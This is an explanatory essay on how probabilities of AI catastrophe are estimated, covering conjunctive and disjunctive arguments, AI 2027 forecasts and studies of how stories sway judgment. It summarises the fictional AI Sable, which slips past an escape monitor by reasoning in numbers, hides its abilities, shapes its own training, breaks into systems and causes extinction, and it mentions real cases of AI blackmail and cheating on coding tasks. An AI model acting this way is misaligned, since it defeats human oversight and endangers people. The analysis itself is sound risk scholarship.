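| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

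The result is a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, kills or disempowers everyone. Bentham's Bulldog called this an insane level of risk and wanted the world to do far more about it. He separately estimated about an 8% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI in other ways, such as people using it as a weapon.

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but said he had avoided it by explicitly assuming at each stage that the other safeguards had failed. He also saw a difference from Silver's forecast. Trump's early victories made his later ones very likely, whereas researchers would still have a good chance of finding something better if ordinary training failed.

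Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered that calling a probability conditional doesn't ensure that it has been adjusted enough for the condition. Bentham's Bulldog had defended his total partly by taking "the outside view on each step", which in practice meant giving moderate figures because each step was uncertain. Harms showed that someone with the same habit could divide the next century into years and give humanity a modest-sounding 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, which would imply a 63% chance of extinction over the century.

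A reader of the original essay objected that mistakes in the five estimates would probably be correlated. For example, suppose there is a 25% chance that alignment is very hard. If it is, ordinary training and better methods would each fail 90% of the time. Otherwise, each would fail 10% of the time. Ordinary training then fails in 30% of cases overall, as in the table. But if it fails, alignment is probably very hard, so the chance that better methods also fail is 70%. Using 70% instead of 30% in the calculation raises the total from 2.6% to 6%.

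Bentham's Bulldog may already have made an adjustment like this, since his 70% chance of success was supposed to be conditional on ordinary training having failed. Readers can't tell from the number alone. They would have to ask why he expects better methods to work in a world where the usual ones didn't, which is a question about AI rather than the conjunction fallacy.

Harms also thought the five stages left out some routes to disaster, including a single hostile AI among many safe ones, a gradual loss of human control, and unforeseen dangers. These would raise the total probability, but neither they nor the correlation between stages would bring it close to Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty without much more pessimistic estimates for the stages.

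### How the scenario had fared by late 2026

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace and found most of the descriptive predictions on schedule. The best score on a standard coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the overall figure to about 75%.

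The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data centres, while the speed-up of AI research, which drives the plot, was at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast.

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that the actual pace was 70–90% of the scenario's. They judged the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. They found the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", less accurate because China had apparently not merged its AI projects.

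Evidence on the speed of research changed sharply in November, after METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had spent 11 weeks examining the AI company Anthropic. According to the summary of METR's findings in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

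Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development.

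Marcus seems to have been right that his first longshot would miss its deadline. At the end of 2025, by the authors' account, AI was helping a lot with coding but much less with the rest of AI research. Less than a year later, it was responsible for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, which put progress ahead of schedule. Marcus had supported his doubts with a long history of overdue promises, such as driverless cars. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

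A detailed story can become less likely while the event it warns about becomes more likely. The exact story in AI 2027 can no longer come true, because China didn't merge its AI projects on schedule. Yet over the same months the authors became more confident that AI would take over AI research in 2027, the central event of the plot.

A step that has happened has a probability of 1, so it no longer reduces the product. In a looser version of the story that allows delays and omits the details about China, research-accelerating AI can count as a step that has happened. If its earlier probability was 5%, removing it makes the product 20 times larger. The table shows the effect for several illustrative values of the other seven steps.

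| Chance of each later step, given those before it | All eight steps, with the first at 5% | After the first step has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 in 100 billion | 8 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 21% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 48% |

The later probabilities matter much more than the factor of 20, and the arrival of the first step may be a reason to change them too. Someone who gave that step 5% may have set the other figures too low because of the same doubts. How far to raise each one depends on how closely it is connected to what has happened. Faster AI research makes superhuman AI researchers more likely to arrive soon, but it is much weaker evidence about what goals such systems would have or how they would act. In the interview published in August, Lifland himself gave less than a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, because keeping them alive would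 take so few of its resources.

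## The extinction story in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

One of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its makers and wipes out humanity. Yudkowsky wrote the book with Soares nearly two decades after warning that adding detail to a forecast makes it less likely to come true. They defend the story by arguing that its ending doesn't depend on the details, because almost any other path to superintelligence would end the same way.

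### Sable and its retelling

In the story, a company called Galvanic trains Sable, an AI that has a long-term memory and reasons mostly in strings of numbers instead of words. Galvanic gives it a large batch of mathematics problems and runs it for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips. Sable's thinking drifts so far from human language that a safeguard against escape doesn't raise the alarm. It solves some of the problems in a way that will make further training strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but doesn't because it wants to avoid attention. Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic's systems and replace a smaller model with one that suits Sable's purposes. Sable also builds a version of itself that specializes in biomedicine. A pandemic follows in several waves, and by the end Sable is superintelligent and humanity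 is extinct. Yudkowsky and Soares mention several plans that Sable could have followed, any one of which would have been enough.

In *One Extinction Scenario*, a note on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the story isn't a prediction. Each choice in a plot may look plausible, but a path made of several such choices is very improbable. In another note, *Why did you pick this setup?*, they compare the order of future breakthroughs to the weather a month from now, which nobody can forecast exactly. They set the story in the near future because that was easier to write, not because they are sure that such events will happen soon. They claim to foresee only the ending, and they base that claim on the arguments in Part I of the book. Multiplying the probabilities of the plot's steps, as Marcus did with AI 2027, would therefore only confirm that the plot is improbable, which they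 already concede.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider it entirely plausible that Galvanic would simply tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that Sable would easily become superintelligent. But in the note *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they explain that such a fast story would have felt less plausible, so they wrote an especially slow and comprehensible one. They call the result "more plausible, and thus less realistic" than the strange future they expect. If a reader finishes the story thinking that events could easily go this way, that is partly because Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it to seem plausible.

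Changing a story's details can show which ones its ending depends on. AI in Context, a video channel run by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, changed many details in its 40-minute retelling. According to the channel's list of differences from the book, its Sable reasons in words, as current chatbots do, runs as many separate copies instead of one mind spread across thousands of chips, and retrains itself directly. The channel wanted to show that more capable versions of present technology might be dangerous enough without a breakthrough in design.

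Extinction therefore doesn't require the memory, the private language or the single vast mind, so showing that one of them is unlikely does little to show that extinction is unlikely. Both versions still require an AI that has goals its makers didn't intend, gets past their safeguards and can defeat humanity once it is free, so those are the parts that need evidence.

But a detail can be optional to the plot and still affect the odds. In the book, the safeguard fails because Sable no longer thinks the way Galvanic's earlier models did. In the video, Sable reasons in words, which gives its makers a better chance of reading its plans, so the safeguard has to fail for another reason. If monitors had a 50% chance of catching a Sable that reasons in words and a 10% chance of catching one that reasons in numbers, its chance of getting past them would be 50% in the video and 90% in the book. Both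 stories end in extinction, but that shows only that their writers could reach that ending either way.

### Many routes to one ending

Yudkowsky and Soares think that ten stories, or a hundred, would be more convincing than one, because they would show how many paths lead to ruin. They sketch three other openings. In one, a breakthrough in memory or learning produces much more capable AI. In another, progress stalls for years until researchers find a new algorithm. In the third, there is no breakthrough. AI slowly spreads through the economy and people patch each problem as it appears, until one ordinary day the AIs become capable of cutting humanity out if they act together.

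These openings make it less important when powerful AI arrives and how. But they all depend on two claims the book defends in Part I, that AI is hard to align and that it would be strong enough to win. If each claim independently has a 50% chance of being true, a hundred stories with different openings can't raise the probability of this kind of takeover above 25%. To add to the total risk, a story has to work without one of these claims, for instance by having people use an obedient AI to kill everyone.

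MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) quotes Jack Rabuck on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's four-hour interview with Yudkowsky. Rabuck thought the two men were talking past each other. In his view, Patel assumed that extinction required a long series of events, so preventing any one of them would save humanity, while Yudkowsky assumed that survival required such a series, so humanity would die out if any one of them failed to happen.

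Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, had already set out Yudkowsky's side of this. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Soares put the probability of ruin from misaligned AI "in our lifetimes" above 90%, and listed what would have to go right to avoid it. Some leading organization would need a workable plan and enough time to carry it out. Researchers would need to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. People inside the organization would need to heed warning signs, tell real solutions from fake ones and stop the technology from leaking. Since failure at any of these points could be enough to cause ruin, he considered ruin disjunctive.

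He also raised the objection that he was committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse by multiplying low chances of success. He agreed that the conditions are correlated, because a civilization competent enough to meet one would probably meet the others, so his estimate of survival could not fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he listed. But he thought this chance was small, citing the American government's response to COVID as evidence.

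Correlation between the conditions can greatly raise the chance that all of them are met. If three conditions each have an independent 20% chance, the chance of meeting all three is 0.8%. Suppose instead that humanity has a 10% chance of turning out to be competent, and that each condition has a 90% chance of being met if it does and about a 12% chance if it doesn't. Each condition still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all three rises to 7.5%. If the chance of competence were 40%, the chance of meeting all three would be at least 29%. Soares's conclusion therefore depends much more on his view of human competence than on the length of his list.

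A commenter, titotal, noticed that the list left out the premise that an early hostile AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. The number of other things that could go wrong doesn't help to determine whether that success would carry over to a conflict with humanity.

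A long list of routes can also inflate an estimate, because small overestimates add up. Someone who gives ten independent routes a 5% chance each, when 1% would be right, gets a total of 40% instead of 9.6%. People rarely do this calculation in public and more often just say that the risk is disjunctive, leaving the listener to assume the total is high and giving critics no figures to dispute.

### Survival stories

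Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, count the routes to safety instead. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might lead it to spare people, or people might reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy them. Any one of these is enough, so destruction requires all four to fail. (The three philosophers count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, and consider the next few thousand years.)

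They imagine several people who each estimate how likely each route to survival is to succeed if the earlier ones have failed, and calculate the probability of humanity's destruction from each person's estimates. The table shows how likely each route is to be the one that saves humanity, based on those estimates.

| Estimates for the four routes, in order | Scientific obstacles | Ban | AI's goals | Oversight | Destruction |
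|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist: 90% each | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist: 50% each | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan": 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 10% | 18% | 36% | 14.4% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan", who trusts a ban most: 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 5% | 28.5% | 13.3% | 5.3% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist: 10% each | 10% | 9% | 8.1% | 7.3% | 65.6% |

For the alignment fan, destruction requires four failures in a row, with a combined probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%. A sceptic could call this a chain of longshots. Someone else could split the same 21.6% equally among an engineered plague, a war and a gradual loss of control, and describe three separate routes to destruction. Alignment can likewise be described as a single route to safety with a 50% chance or, closer to how Soares describes it, as three hurdles with about a 79% chance of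 clearing each. None of these descriptions changes the probability, so calling destruction conjunctive or disjunctive doesn't settle how likely it is.

The estimates matter far more, since the pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this ratio to the chance of survival, which differs only by a factor of about three. Their conclusion is more modest than Soares's. They conclude that someone who sees an 80% chance that at least one of the two routes that prevent powerful AI will succeed must still be at least 75% sure that one of the other two will, to keep the risk at 5% or less.

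They wanted to shift the burden of proof onto people who expect survival, because a story of survival can be as speculative as a story of destruction. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. This makes optimists state their reasons, but any single happy story will also be improbable, and the total chance of survival depends on how many routes lead to it. Adding a fifth route to survival with a 50% chance would halve every figure in the table's last column. Cappelen and colleagues leave readers to add "other survival stories", though they doubt that these would vindicate the strong optimist.

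### The charge that stories replace evidence

An argument that predicts an outcome but not the path to it is hard to test in advance. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) consider this the main fault of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three have a stake in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, and they say their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

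Barnett and colleagues complain that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is fiction. The chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals spends about 800 words on two aliens watching the Earth and more than 1,400 on a fictional AI called Mink, but in their view offers practically no empirical research. They want the theory to make predictions about existing AI that could prove false, and don't demand evidence from a superintelligence that nobody has built. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some real cases online, including an AI that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare, and more human than alien.

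Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay was also posted, gave two arguments that don't rely on a story. One said that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable, so logical reasoning can justify concern before there is direct evidence. Another pointed out that goals needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims could also cause a disaster.

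Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument rests on Part I. That answers the charge about Sable, but not about the aliens and Mink, who appear in Part I. Anyone who sets all the fiction aside still has to judge whether AI would be hard to align and strong enough to win. Experiments on existing systems can test at least some of the reasoning about alignment.

### What a story can teach its reader

Readers had defended the use of stories as early as 2007, in comments on Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details*. Richard wrote that a futuristic story usually means "something like this will happen", not that events will unfold exactly as described. *Frankenstein* has almost no chance of coming true as written, he wrote, but it conveys the danger of reckless experiments to people who would struggle with a general statement. He also warned that some readers take the fictional details to be the claim itself.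 Nick Tarleton added that a detail can give readers new information, so the forecasters who read about Poland may have had good reason to give a higher estimate.

Another commenter, Hastings, later offered a mathematical example. It is very hard to tell if a certain enormous number has a factor beginning with 2, but once someone names the factor, a computer can check it in seconds. A person who has been shown the factor might therefore be more confident in the detailed statement than someone else is in the vague one. Richard Kennaway replied that the check is new information, which makes the vague statement certain too. Likewise, if readers learn something from a takeover story that makes its plot more credible, they should also revise their estimate of AI takeover in general, which must stay at least as high as their estimate for the plot.

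This puts some limit on how much a story should change people's estimates. If a reader gives extinction by AI a 2% chance, then learns of a separate route that she had overlooked and considers 1% likely, her new estimate should be about 3%. It could reasonably rise to 20% if the story also changed her mind about something that many routes share, such as whether an AI could hide its plans. Without such a change, a rise to 20% would mean the story had influenced her more than its information justifies.

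Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, argue that people are usually right to treat details as information. Hearing that Linda is a bank teller suggests she has changed since her student days, while hearing she is also a feminist suggests she hasn't. The researchers gave 191 computer science students either a short Linda problem or a version in which programmers search a database and happen to get one record. In the ordinary version, 64% chose the feminist bank teller, compared with 39% in the database version, where students could learn nothing about a real person from the answer.

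The database version also listed occupation and political outlook as separate fields, which may have made it easier to see that one group contains the other, so the experiment doesn't show that learning made the difference. Maguire and colleagues also defend a measure of how unsurprising an outcome would be, and they accept that a bet on a combination pays out less often than a bet on one of its parts. Someone who finds the Sable story unsurprising should still prefer to bet on an AI takeover of any kind rather than on that specific story.

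### Evidence on how examples change estimates

No published experiment appears to have measured how an AI takeover story changes people's estimates of the probability of extinction. The evidence comes from studies of other subjects, such as illness, travel and elections, and it is mixed.

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. It found that people judge an event more probable when its description lists the specific possibilities it includes, and less probable when its alternatives are listed this way. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford by describing a young woman with abdominal pain. Some of the doctors estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the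 last category 50%. The others saw a list that named three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The combined estimate for everything except the original two diagnoses rose to 69%, and the estimate for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

In another of their tests, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv each judged the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a man with a heart attack, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. When medical students judged only whether he would survive his stay or die during it, their estimates of 78% and 21% added up to almost 100%. The doctors had given too much weight to the outcome they were asked about and too little to the unnamed alternatives. A reader of the Sable story also considers one detailed future without equally detailed alternatives.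 Cappelen and colleagues' list of ways to survive could have the opposite effect, although they wrote it to show that the danger is serious.

Even open-minded experts may overestimate probabilities after working through scenarios. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which experts worked through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%, and the more open-minded experts were more prone to this error.

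But an untypical example can lower an estimate. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 students questions such as how likely a girl who loved stuffed animals was to hate some types of pets. The average answer across the questions was 56.2% without an example, 57.3% with a typical one ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") and 44.6% with an untypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"), although all three versions covered the same pets. The untypical examples made little difference when students had only studied them beforehand for a memory test, rather than reading them in the question. Those students answered 55.0% on average.

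Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease". The researchers proposed that the named examples replace the more typical ones people would have thought of themselves. Sable's plague might therefore make disaster seem less likely to someone who pictures an AI disaster as a failed power grid. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, also found in six studies that detail often lowered estimates, especially when the detail was already easy to bring to mind. They attributed this to longer descriptions being harder to process.

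Anyone who does write ten stories of ruin will probably persuade more people if the stories differ. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai ran four experiments with 1,115 people and found that varied examples generally produced higher probability estimates than similar ones. One question was whether an Italian businessman would travel to Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city. The version with similar examples named Warsaw, Budapest and Prague. The higher estimates weren't necessarily more accurate, since both versions covered every city in Europe.

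Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Carroll's *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) found that students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning the presidential election thought he was more likely to win. Other researchers found that homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when later given the chance. But *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, by Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, first published in 1985, showed that imagining a disease made people think they were more likely to catch it if it was easy to imagine, and less likely if it was hard. Yudkowsky and Soares may therefore have made extinction seem more probable by choosing a slow, comprehensible takeover. The sudden takeover they left out would give humanity less time to respond, but readers who struggled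 to imagine it might have been less worried.
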